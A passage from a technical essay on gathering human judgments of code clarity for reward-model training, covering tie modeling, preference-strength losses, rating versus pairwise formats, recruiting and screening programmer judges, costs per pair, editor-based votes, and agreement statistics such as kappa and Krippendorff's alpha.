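The simplest protection against such arbitrary choices is to let judges say that they see no real difference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left that option out to discourage judges from avoiding a decision and to make them look harder. Their judges had to call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other. But after the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair and rounded the result, 22% of the pairs still scored zero, meaning no preference, and the researchers excluded them from training. Without a midpoint, many of the ties showed up in the averages instead of in the individual judgments, and there they look the same as real disagreement.

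A tie option also has a drawback, because judges differ in how readily they use it. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 26%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. This is a reason to word the option carefully, for example as "no difference that would matter to a reader", and to monitor each judge's rate of ties during the pilot.

Collectors often throw ties away before training, as Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, did, because the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner. This wastes useful information. If several judges see no difference between a loop and an equivalent single expression, the reward model should give the two similar scores, and it can learn that only from pairs like this one. The Davidson extension of the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1970, adds the tie as a third outcome:

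$$P(i \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}+\nu e^{(r_i+r_j)/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu e^{(r_i+r_j)/2}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}+\nu e^{(r_i+r_j)/2}}.$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores, and $\nu$ measures how readily judges declare a tie. When $\nu = 0$, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. For two equally clear functions, the chance of a tie is $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so if judges call a third of such pairs ties, $\nu$ is 1. The table uses this value.

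| Score difference | Higher-scoring code chosen | Tie | Lower-scoring code chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Among the judges who do choose, the split is the same as before. At a score difference of 1, for example, 51 out of 70 prefer the higher-scoring snippet, which is again about 73%. The loss for a recorded tie is the negative logarithm of the tie probability, which is smallest when the scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together. A cruder method counts each tie as half a win for either side, which also pulls the scores together and needs no new parameter. Because judges differ so much in their use of ties, a single $\nu$ for everyone is only an approximation. With enough answers per judge, the collector can fit a separate value for each.

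### Recording how strong a preference is

A plain choice does not distinguish a judge who barely prefers one version from a judge who finds the other one unreadable. The collector can ask, and then use the answer in the loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as $m = 1$, 2 and 3, and compared two ways of including $m$:

$$\text{margin loss} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m), \qquad \text{scaled loss} = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

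As before, $r_c$ is the score of the chosen item and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. The margin loss demands a larger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss treats a strong preference as if the same pair appeared in the data two or three times. Suppose the model currently scores the chosen function 1 point higher:

| Judge's answer | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
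|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Better | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |

On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that each pair a better answer with a worse one, models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When the researchers started from a model already trained on ratings, the scores were 92.7 for the ordinary loss, 93.0 for the margin loss and 93.7 for the scaled loss. The gain from scaling is about one point in both cases. The benchmark's coding tasks test whether a model scores correct code above incorrect code, so they don't show whether using preference strength would help a model judge clarity.

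"Much better" is a point on a scale, so judges who overuse 1s and 5s will probably overuse it too. Under the scaled loss, each of their choices would count up to three times as much as a more restrained judge's. A collector should compare how often each judge uses the strongest answer before giving it extra weight. The direction of a choice is still usable even if the judge overuses that answer.

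### Ratings and choices on the same material

Direct comparisons of ratings and pairwise choices have produced different results on how much the format matters. In the data of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, it mattered little. The strength and direction of the choices correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings. A reward model trained to predict the ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best model trained from scratch on choices scored 92.7. The choices did add some detail, because about 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings and 45.5% of those still had a consistent winner, which is roughly one pair in eight overall. But each judge rated both answers immediately before choosing between them, which may have made the two formats agree more closely, since few people would rate one answer higher and then pick the other.

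Bansal and colleagues had judges rate a language model's answers on a scale of 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the choice did not match the order implied by the ratings. Picking at random from the three outcomes would produce a mismatch 67% of the time. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement, since people's choices matched the majority of three other judges only about 63% of the time. But people also seemed to apply different standards, preferring denser answers when rating and more accurate ones when choosing. Something similar could happen with code. A judge who sees one function might check whether it has a comment and sensible names, while a judge comparing two versions might look mainly at the lines that differ.

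Testing reward models in only one format can favor the model trained in that format. In the same study, the researchers trained one reward model on ratings and one on choices, both from a language model's judgments, and used each to select the best of several answers. When people evaluated the selected answers by choosing, the choice-trained model improved on the original system by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the choice-trained model gained 4 points and the rating-trained model 5.

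The painting study allows the closest comparison, because the same experts judged the same 150 paintings in both formats. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all judges produce the same ranking and close to 0 if their rankings have nothing in common. It was 0.697 for ratings and 0.795 for choices. This difference somewhat overstates the advantage of choices, because each painting's place in an expert's ranking was based on a single rating but about 24 comparisons, and more judgments mean less noise. The experts also knew all the paintings by the time they chose. A fairer test is to convert each expert's ratings into choices on the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of the pairs after this conversion, compared with 42.4% when they chose directly. Choices therefore still produced more agreement, though familiarity with the paintings may account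 for part of the difference.

Choosing between pairs took the 15 experts 108 hours in total, while rating took about 7. A single choice was not much slower than a single rating, with typical times of 21 to 28 seconds per pair and 12 to 46 seconds per painting. Choosing took longer because there were 612 pairs for every 50 paintings. One expert who chose for about 7 hours produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with that of the full panel. Three experts, rating for less than half an hour each, reached 0.91. These correlations are not strictly comparable, because each is with the full panel's ranking in the same format, but ratings clearly deliver more per hour if the goal is a rough ranking of many items.

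A reward model does not need a ranking of the training items. Each choice enters the loss directly, and the network applies what it learns from one pair to code in others, so a function can be useful even if it appears in only one pair. One choice should be compared with two ratings, since both require the judge to read two functions. Scalabrino's quickest student took 36 seconds per method, and at that pace ten hours would yield 1,000 ratings or about 500 choices. If the ratings cover the same 500 pairs, the collector can subtract them to get 500 comparisons, but many close pairs will have equal scores, and the differences will include the judge's drift between one rating and the next. In early experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried training on comparisons derived from ratings and got poor results. For pairs of code, choices therefore probably waste less of the reading time. Timings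 from paintings are a rough guide at best, because people take in a painting at a glance but have to read a function line by line.

### Rankings, alone and after discussion

Ranking several versions of a function can yield more comparisons for the same reading time. A judge who ranks four versions reads four functions and supplies six comparisons. These are less informative than six separate choices, because misreading one version can spoil three of them. The judge also has to keep all four versions in mind at once, which seems manageable for versions as short as the invoice function.

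Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, let the judges discuss their rankings using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. Five engineers with senior-level experience ranked eight Java methods of 18 to 22 lines by how hard they were to understand. In the first round, each engineer described what every method did, explained its difficulty and then ranked all eight, with ties allowed. In the second, they read anonymous summaries of the others' assessments and a list of the points on which the rankings conflicted. In the third, they took part in a moderated discussion in an anonymous online forum. They could revise their rankings in both later rounds, and each round was meant to take a week.

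| Round | Kendall's *W* | Pairs ordered the same way by all five | Pairs with conflicting orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 13 of 28 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 17 of 28 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 21 of 28 | 4 |

For each remaining pair, some engineers ranked the two methods as tied and the others all put them in the same order. By the study's own definition, its final rankings contain five conflicts rather than four, but this doesn't change the trend. In the end, the engineers agreed on the two easiest methods and nearly agreed on the two hardest, but they didn't fully agree on the order of those in between.

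The rise in *W* shows that the engineers came to agree, but not that their judgments improved. Discussion can improve a judgment, for example when one engineer points out a special case that the others had missed, but it can also lead people to give way to a majority or to agree just to end a three-week argument. Anonymity kept the engineers from deferring to a senior colleague, but they could still see when they were outnumbered, and the organizers encouraged consensus without requiring it. The pressure to agree cannot have been overwhelming, because one engineer held out to the end, ranking a method as easier than two others when all four colleagues said the opposite.

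A control group could separate the two explanations by ranking the methods three times without seeing anyone else's answers, but Arvan and colleagues describe no such group. The final ranking correlated at 0.86 with the time that students needed to predict what the methods would return, so it reflects more than a compromise among five people. But this correlation would be evidence that the discussion helped only if the first-round ranking matched those times less well.

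Delphi panels are too slow for collecting training data, since three rounds with five engineers produced an ordering of eight methods. The panel's judgments also reflect what colleagues pointed out during discussion, whereas a reward model should predict how clear code is to most programmers, who read it alone. Delphi panels are better suited to building a small, carefully examined set of pairs for testing. The collector should save the first-round answers, because nobody can reconstruct the judges' independent opinions after the discussion.

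### Choosing a format

Most of the training data should be pairwise choices between versions of code written for the same request, because a reward model is mainly used to rank such versions. Five answers are enough: A is much clearer, A is slightly clearer, there is no difference that would matter to a reader, B is slightly clearer, or B is much clearer. Ties should stay in the training data, either modeled with the Davidson formula or counted as half a win for each version. The loss should take account of "much" versus "slightly" only if that improves predictions of choices the model was not trained on.

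Ratings are the right format when the collector needs an absolute level of clarity, for example to decide which functions are too unclear to keep in a dataset, or a rough ordering of more code than judges could compare in pairs. Every judge should rate some of the same functions, each in a different random order, and the collector should keep the individual ratings as well as the averages. A collector who needs both a ranking and an absolute level can gather pairwise choices and also have judges rate a few dozen functions, which takes each judge well under an hour at the speeds above.

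## Who should judge, and what it costs

The speeds quoted so far came from students rating Java methods and experts comparing paintings. A reward model for production code should predict what working programmers find clear, but working programmers are harder to recruit than students and cost more. Before paying for them, anyone collecting these judgments needs to know how professional experience affects them.

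### What experience changes

Clarity depends partly on the reader. Someone who writes Python every day can probably take in the compact invoice function at a glance, because a sum over a filtered list is a familiar pattern. A second-year student may have to work through it piece by piece and find the loop easier. Neither is mistaken, since each is reporting how clear the code is to them. The judges should therefore resemble the people who will read the code the reward model helps to shape.

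Researchers have mostly studied students, who are cheap and easy to recruit. According to Arvan and colleagues, about 90% of studies of code comprehension between 2010 and 2019 included them. But students and professionals read code differently. In eye-tracking research that Arvan and colleagues cite, experienced programmers jumped to the parts relevant to the code's purpose, whereas novices read from top to bottom. Experts focused on units of code that perform a task and on how objects interact, while novices focused on structure and literal statements and were more easily distracted by irrelevant material. These findings are about how people read code, so they don't establish that the two groups would disagree about which functions are clearer.

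In Arvan and colleagues' own experiment, the 44 students generally needed more time to predict the output of methods that the Delphi panel had ranked as harder, but their difficulty ratings followed the panel's ranking only weakly. This may be partly because the students rated one method at a time, while the engineers compared all eight. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that students' ratings can replace engineers' judgments.

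A judge's knowledge of the relevant field matters, as well as years of experience. One of the eight methods computes an angle from two coordinates, which is easier to follow if you know trigonometry and floating-point arithmetic. Arvan and colleagues asked the students how well they knew such topics and checked the answers with multiple-choice questions. Prior knowledge mildly predicted how accurately students answered questions about the code. Almost any programmer can judge an invoice function, but code for graphics or cryptography should go to people who know the field, unless the aim is code that outsiders can follow.

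Experts can also be poor judges of what others find hard. Arvan and colleagues looked for engineers who had mentored junior colleagues, partly because mentors have practice assessing how others understand code. A collector could ask potential raters about mentoring too.

### Finding people who can program

Strict criteria leave few candidates. Arvan and colleagues invited about 30 people from their professional networks. Six met the criteria, and five took part, each receiving a $50 gift card. Five participants were enough for a Delphi panel but would be too few to judge thousands of pairs.

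Recruitment platforms such as Prolific reach many more people, but Prolific does not verify the skills that applicants claim. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (Alami, Zahedi and Ernst, 2024) describes screening applicants there for three studies. In the first study 436 of 914 applicants passed, and in the second 480 of 1,000, about 48% both times. The pass rate doesn't measure programming ability, because the screening included no programming task and also removed programmers who didn't work on agile teams, which the studies required. But a free-text question did expose some pretenders, who pasted the question back as their answer or admitted that they knew nothing about the topic.

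Short programming questions used to work well for screening out non-programmers. *Do you really code?* (2021) tested 16 of them on 249 people, including confirmed programmers, non-programmers and workers from a crowdsourcing platform. It recommended six, with time limits, including questions about what a compiler does and what a few lines of pseudocode return. Three years later, Alami and colleagues avoided such questions because anyone with a chatbot could answer them quickly.

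Alami and colleagues recruited people to interview for their third study. They asked applicants to write a small function, such as one that reverses a string, to explain the differences between kinds of software testing, and to describe a project they had contributed to. They also warned applicants that they would check for AI-written answers. Of 200 entries, 197 passed, but about 30% of applicants dropped out after starting. The researchers think many of these people were unqualified and gave up at the programming task, though some may not have wanted to be interviewed.

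These tasks are much weaker evidence today because a current model can write both the function and a believable story about a project. Alami and colleagues used ChatGPT to detect AI-written answers, and it flagged two, but the number it missed is unknown. A ten-minute video call in which the applicant explains an unfamiliar function is harder to fake. Referrals from colleagues and a public record of past work also help.

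A vendor can recruit the judges, but the collector then has less control over how they learn the task. Wang and colleagues hired the judges for HelpSteer3-Preference through two companies. Scale AI supplied the programmers and most of the other judges, and Translated supplied those for languages other than English. The most common result was a clear preference for one answer in Scale AI's parts and no preference in Translated's. The researchers suspect that Scale AI may have trained its judges, deliberately or not, to state stronger preferences, although the multilingual tasks may also have produced smaller differences between answers. A collector who uses a vendor should ask to see its training material.

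### Qualification pairs and checks during the work

A qualification test should check the ability the collector will rely on. Someone guessing would pass the eight-pair test of Mokhova and colleagues only once in 256 attempts, but its questions were about features such as the amount of commenting, and a person can count comments without understanding the code. For the comprehension question proposed earlier, a better test is to ask applicants what the code does. For example, the collector could ask whether the invoice function's total includes an unpaid invoice dated exactly on the cutoff. It doesn't, because the code requires a later date. An applicant who can't work that out from either version can't judge which one makes it easier.

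Clarity judgments have no answer key, so checks during the work have to look for inconsistency. The collector can show some pairs again an hour later with the sides swapped. A judge who prefers the left version both times has chosen by position rather than by the code. The collector can also include a few pairs with an extreme difference, such as one version with every name replaced by a random letter. Even careful judges occasionally misread code, so one surprising answer proves little, but several are a reason to review the rest of that judge's work.

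Mokhova and colleagues also checked for mechanical clicking before asking judges for written reasons. They measured how varied each judge's answers were, how often the answer changed from one pair to the next, whether it alternated regularly between left and right, and how often the judge used the two middle answers. These measures catch people who keep pressing the same key, but they can also flag honest judges. Someone who dislikes comments will keep choosing the same side unless the commented version is randomly placed on the left or right. A limit on middle answers may exclude people who see little difference between the versions.

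Judges who let a language model answer for them are hard to catch. Wang and colleagues banned language models but allowed web searches, and a ban alone can't identify the judges who break it. Mokhova and colleagues first ran a small trial in which four judges each explained two earlier choices. They compared these explanations with ones from ChatGPT and Gemini, by reading them and by using an automatic measure of textual similarity. This method works only when there is text to compare, and a judge can easily ask a model to write more casually to avoid detection.

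It is even harder to tell from a click whether a judge used a model. The collector can have several models answer the same pairs and look for judges who match one of them far more often than the other judges do. Software can also record whether a judge copies the code or leaves the window. Neither proves that the judge used a model, since an honest judge may, for example, make the same choices as one. Alami and colleagues point out that refusing payment damages a worker's record on Prolific, so if the collector only suspects a judge, it is fairer to pay the person and exclude the answers. Supervision solves the problem when the collection is small enough. Arvan and colleagues had their students work in a room with a researcher present.

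### Confident and wrong

Liu and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed figures on how well programmers judge code and how long it takes them. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, contains the 145 preference pairs described earlier and 1,219 pairs with a known answer. Tests determined the correct version in 660 of these 1,219 pairs, a count of processor instructions determined the faster one in 352, and a vulnerability scanner determined the safer one in 207. Three of the 18 developers judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. Two thirds of the developers had a computer science degree, and nearly all had programmed for more than two years. 43% rated themselves advanced in Python, and the rest intermediate.

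| Which version is ... | "High" confidence | "Very high" confidence | No winner | Accuracy | Accuracy when there was a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct? | 68.2% | 31.8% | 18.8% | 84.9% | 93% |
| faster? | 88.7% | 11.3% | 10.6% | 74.9% | 78% |
| safer? | 80.8% | 19.2% | 73.9% | 59.7% | 87% |

The accuracy figures count a pair without a winner as half right, which is what guessing would score on average. The last column excludes those pairs. No developer reported low confidence on any of the three questions. They were "very" confident more often about security than about speed, although their accuracy on security was much lower. When they picked one version as safer, they were usually right. Their main failure was calling 73.9% of the security pairs equal. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, since vulnerability scanners raise false alarms, but probably not most of them.

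A developer who has never heard of a vulnerability and compares two pieces of code, one of which contains it, will think both are harmless and have no reason for doubt. A judge's stated confidence can therefore be high because the judge missed a problem. Similarly, someone judging clarity may confidently call two functions equally easy to change because they didn't think of the change that would break one of them. The effect may be smaller for clarity, since programmers probably have more practice noticing unclear code than insecure code, but confidence is still a poor basis for weighting or discarding judgments. Asking the judge a question about what the code does is a more reliable check.

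Each judgment took 7.8 minutes on average, and 99% took less than 26 minutes. Correctness pairs took 6.8 minutes, while efficiency and security pairs took about 9. Weighting these two figures by the number of pairs gives exactly 7.8, so the average doesn't include the preference pairs. Clarity judgments should take less time, because some developers tested the code by hand to find bugs, and judging clarity doesn't require that.

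### What a pair costs

Three developers who each spend 7.8 minutes on a pair take 23.4 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues priced this time at $6.10, based on California's minimum wage, or about $15.60 an hour. Few experienced programmers would work for that rate. At $80 an hour, a plausible rate for a professional in a high-wage country, each pair would cost about $31, and 10,000 pairs would cost $312,000.

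Dropping disputed pairs makes each remaining pair more expensive. Liu and colleagues kept only 145 of their 309 preference tasks, or 47%. At that rate, a collector would need about 21,300 pairs to keep 10,000, and would spend about $665,000. Keeping the disputed pairs would save more than half of that money.

Mokhova and colleagues spent far less. In their pilot, a judge compared about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds, and they paid €14 an hour for the main task. At that pace, three judgments of a pair cost about €0.47, and all 2,944 pairs cost roughly €1,400 in pay for the choices. The pace is suspiciously fast, because it leaves 20 seconds for each snippet, while Scalabrino's quickest student needed 36 seconds per method. Shorter snippets may explain some of the difference, but judges may also have relied on the labels above the code instead of reading it closely.

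The next table shows how strongly the time per judgment affects the budget. It assumes 10,000 pairs with three judges each.

| Time per judgment | Where the figure comes from | Cost at $15.60 an hour | Cost at $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Mokhova and colleagues, choice only | $5,200 | $26,700 |
| 72 seconds | Scalabrino's quickest student, two methods | $9,400 | $48,000 |
| 7.8 minutes | Liu and colleagues, correctness, speed and security | $61,000 | $312,000 |
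| 10 minutes | Mokhova and colleagues, with written reasons | $78,000 | $400,000 |

The collector should time a few judges on real pairs before setting a budget. A judge who reads two 20-line functions to the end, as the proposed question asks, will probably need more than a minute but much less than eight. Written reasons are worth having in the pilot, but writing them slowed Mokhova and colleagues' judges from 90 pairs an hour to six, so asking for them throughout would use up most of the money.

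Published pay rates are rare. Mokhova and colleagues (2026) report hourly rates of €14 for choices, €15 for written reasons, €22 for a survey of 25 engineers and €28 for the qualification test. In the HelpSteer2-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues report only that Scale AI's pay depends on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living. Rates of €14 to €28 evidently attract people with a computer science degree who can pass a short test, but they are weak evidence of what it takes to attract a senior engineer, who may earn several times as much at work.

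Screening costs money too. Mokhova and colleagues' test took 15 minutes, so each applicant received about €7. If half of the applicants failed, as in Alami and colleagues' first two studies, finding 73 judges would mean paying 146 people about €1,000 in total, nearly as much as the choices themselves cost. Keeping good judges for longer is therefore cheaper, but the data will then reflect fewer people's tastes.

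Liu and colleagues estimated that having a large language model judge a pair would cost about a hundredth as much as having three people judge it. They trained preference models on synthetic pairs partly because human judgments are expensive.

### Choices made inside the editor

Programmers who use AI tools are constantly accepting or rejecting code, so a collector could record those decisions instead of hiring judges. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the VS Code editor that shows two models' suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other. The user accepts the upper one with Tab or the lower one with Shift-Tab, or ignores both and keeps typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes. They got free use of the models instead of pay. The tasks were real and the judges knew the surrounding code, which is difficult to arrange in a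 paid study. The main expense was running the models, which produced more than 4.5 million suggestions, or about 390 for every vote.

Users voted after a median of 7 seconds and picked the upper suggestion 86% of the time. Since the order was random, this habit does not favor any particular model, but it adds a lot of noise. If some users pick the upper suggestion automatically and the others make a real choice, picking the upper one half of the time, then 72% of the votes must be automatic (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86). Only about 3,200 of the 11,604 votes would then reflect a judgment of the code.

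That calculation may be too pessimistic. Even users who chose the upper suggestion took a median of 6 seconds, so they apparently read it. Perhaps they accepted it because it was good enough. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, had other people judge 30 of the same pairs, and the majority agreed with the original user on 83% of them. If 72% of the votes were automatic, agreement should not exceed about 64%. But with only 30 pairs, the 83% is uncertain by more than ten points in either direction.

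Speed also affects these votes. Chi and colleagues found that users were less likely to vote at all when suggestions arrived slowly. Their study showed both suggestions together so that speed could not decide between them. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor and the agent Devin, deliberately let speed count. Its Arena Mode gave two agents the same task and let users vote as soon as one had finished. Windsurf made the mode free for a week to attract votes, and Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports 40,000 votes in one week.

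In the early results, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting beat the same model on medium, and Gemini 3 Pro on low beat Gemini 3 Pro on high. These models are unlikely to have written better code by thinking less, so users were probably rewarding speed. Cognition wanted to measure this trade-off between speed and code quality, and its product manager concluded that "the people want speed". A reward model trained on such votes as if they were clarity judgments would learn to reward the habits of fast models. According to Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), which shows the final results from June 2026, the chosen response also became the starting point for the user's next request, which gave users a further reason to pick whichever response worked.

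Function dominates on the other platforms too. In *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 458 users highlighted code in their editor, described a change and accepted 2,672 edits. The researchers wanted a benchmark that tests could score, so they removed trivial edits and purely stylistic ones, such as adding a comment. The functional edits that remained were mostly new features (43%), changes to existing ones (27%) and bug fixes (22%). Some of the removed edits would be more relevant to someone collecting clarity judgments.

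On other sites, users may not look at the code at all. Users of *BigCodeArena* (2025) can run the programs before voting, and many of their requests are for websites, games and diagrams. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) contains 6,858 choices between finished websites, all made by users who spent one to ten minutes trying them out. Clicking through a website for a minute prepares users well to judge the website, but it shows them nothing about the source code.

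Clarity does seem to play a part in choices made inside the editor. Mittal and colleagues had a language model mark which of two pieces of code better met each of several criteria, then calculated how well each criterion predicted the choices of users and of model judges. For both code suggestions and edits, developers gave more weight to explicitness and clarity than the model judges did. In one example, a user chose the suggestion that spelled out the first step of a calculation, while five of eight model judges preferred the one that left it implicit. But a language model decided which version was clearer, so the study can't show that the programmers would have agreed. It also had only about 500 choices of each type.

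After a user accepts one of two suggestions that both pass the project's tests, such a tool could occasionally ask which was easier to understand. The company running it would need permission to keep the code, since a reward model can't learn from a vote without the code. Chi and colleagues let users withhold their code and at first released only a small set of examples they had checked by hand. Without the clarity question, editor votes are more useful for finding realistic code to show to paid judges than as clarity judgments.

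### More judges or more pairs

Editor votes usually provide one judgment per pair, while Liu and colleagues and Mokhova and colleagues paid for three. A collector who can afford 30,000 judgments could cover 10,000 pairs with three judges each or 30,000 pairs with one. If a single judge agrees with most programmers 70% of the time, the majority of three does so $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ of the time. Tripling the cost of a pair therefore raises its label's accuracy by only eight percentage points.

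A reward model learns from many pairs at once, so it doesn't need every label to be right. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often programmers prefer descriptive names to short ones. The answer varies from one piece of code to another, with variance $\tau^2$, and individual choices about the same pair vary with variance $\sigma^2$. With $N$ pairs and $k$ judges per pair, the variance of the estimated average is

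$$\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Nk} = \frac{k\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{B},$$

where $B = Nk$ is the total number of judgments. If $B$ is fixed, a larger $k$ can only make the estimate less precise. For example, suppose programmers prefer descriptive names 70% of the time on average, and this share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 3,000 judgments, the standard error is 0.84 points with one judge per pair, 0.92 with three and 1.17 with ten.

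The difference between one judge and three is small in this example, but the formula covers only one feature. New pairs also give the reward model new names, structures and problems, which repeated judgments of old pairs cannot do. But each new pair has to be generated, tested and given context, and if that costs as much as several judgments, the collector should have each pair judged more than once. The formula also assumes that judgments are independent. If one person judges thousands of pairs, the model may learn that person's taste, so the collector should spread the pairs over many judges.

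Some pairs still need several judges. With one answer per pair, the collector cannot tell whether programmers disagree about the code or the judge was careless, and a test set needs more reliable labels than a training set. If a pilot shows that a judgment takes two minutes, 30,000 judgments take 1,000 hours and cost $80,000 at $80 an hour. To meet both needs, the collector could use 24,000 of them on training pairs with one judge each and the other 6,000 on 600 pairs with ten judges each. Ten judges are enough to distinguish near-unanimous pairs from evenly split ones, though a 70% majority has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

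## Measuring disagreement and combining conflicting judgments

With ten judges on a pair, a collector can see whether programmers agree about it. The obvious single measure of agreement across a whole collection is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer, but that share can be high even when the judges' answers are barely related.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two judges each call 85 of 100 snippets readable. They both say "readable" for 75 snippets and both say "unreadable" for 5, so they agree on 80%. But two people who ignored the code and said "readable" at random 85% of the time would agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$. An agreement coefficient measures how much of the distance between chance and full agreement the judges covered. With observed agreement $A_o$ and chance agreement $A_c$, Cohen's kappa is

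$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_c}{1 - A_c} = \frac{0.80 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.22.$$

If each judge had called half the snippets readable and the judges had still agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.60. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) shows the same effect in medical data. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, but kappa was 0.18 because they had answered "yes" for nearly all of them. When the researchers rebalanced the answers and kept the number of agreements at 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

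Kappa compares two judges who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of judges, even if each sees different items. As Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, explain, kappa estimates chance agreement from each judge's own habits, while alpha estimates it from everyone's labels pooled together. Alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives the formula for two labels:

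$$D_e = \frac{2ab}{N(N-1)}, \qquad D_o = \frac{2}{N}\sum_i \frac{a_i b_i}{a_i + b_i - 1}.$$

Here $a_i$ judges called snippet $i$ readable and $b_i$ called it unreadable. The totals over all snippets are $a$ and $b$, and $N = a + b$. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.20 and $D_e$ is 0.256, so alpha is also 0.22. A version of alpha for rating scales treats ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

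*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports the convention that an alpha above 0.667 supports tentative conclusions and one above 0.80 supports strong ones. If 85% of labels are "readable", two judges would have to agree on 91.5% of snippets to reach 0.667. These thresholds are a poor test of clarity judgments, because a low alpha can mean that programmers have different tastes, which a collector may want to record. The coefficient is also uncertain in small samples. With 100 snippets and the same share of "readable" labels, 80% agreement has a margin of error of about 8 points, so kappa could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. Passonneau and Carpenter note that researchers rarely report such intervals.

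For pairwise choices, kappa depends on how the collector codes the answers. Suppose two judges compare commented with uncommented versions, each picks the commented one 85% of the time, and they agree on 80% of pairs. Coded as "commented" or "uncommented", their answers give a kappa of 0.22. Coded as "left" or "right", with the sides assigned at random, the same answers have a chance agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0.60. The higher figure includes the judges' shared preference for comments, while the lower one measures only whether they agree on which pairs are exceptions. A collector should report both, along with the raw percentage.

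### How much programmers agree about readable code

In the survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues mentioned earlier, 390 programmers assessed an average of seven snippets each, giving about 23 yes-or-no answers for each of the 120 AI-generated Java snippets. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.14 overall, 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones. If 70% of all answers were "readable", an alpha of 0.14 would mean that two programmers agreed 64% of the time, compared with 58% by chance.

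Agreement also rose with experience among Buse and Weimer's students. *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students*, a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalyzed their ratings and found an alpha of about 0.14 among first-year students, 0.28 in the second year, and 0.33 in the third and fourth years. Yet the average rankings from the second-year group and the combined third- and fourth-year group were close, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Individual ratings contain a lot of noise and personal taste, much of which cancels out in a group average.

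Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) then tested whether developers with a similar background would agree more, in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*. Ten Java programmers from one company, JetBrains, rated the same 30 snippets on a five-point scale. Agreement on readability was 0.78, which the researchers called good. The programmers agreed well on structure (0.81) and nesting (0.80), less on naming (0.67), and not at all on whether the colors were balanced (−0.03).

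The 0.78 is not an alpha, however. It is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between snippets rather than between judges. Researchers can calculate it for a single judge or for the average of all judges, and the paper doesn't state which it reports. The choice matters a great deal. If a single judge has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ judges has

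$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}.$$

*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions* (2026) had raters judge how clear chatbots' answers were, and reports a reliability of 0.21 for one rater and 0.45 for the average of three. The following comparison applies the formula to the two programmer studies, treating alpha as a single judge's reliability, which is approximately correct.

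| Study | One judge | Average of ten judges |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 390 programmers | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Ten JetBrains developers, if 0.78 describes one judge | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Ten JetBrains developers, if 0.78 describes the average | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The last row is the more plausible reading, because a figure of 0.78 for a single judge would be far above anything else in research on code readability. The improvement would then be from 0.14 to 0.26, a real gain but much smaller than it appears from the published figures. Part of it could come from the five-point scale, which records more than a yes or no. The researchers also suggest that missing values may have lowered the earlier alpha, but alpha is designed to handle them. By the same formula, the average of the first survey's 23 answers per snippet has a reliability of about 0.79, so a collection can have a very low alpha and still rank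 its snippets fairly well.

### Seventy professionals and 519 classes

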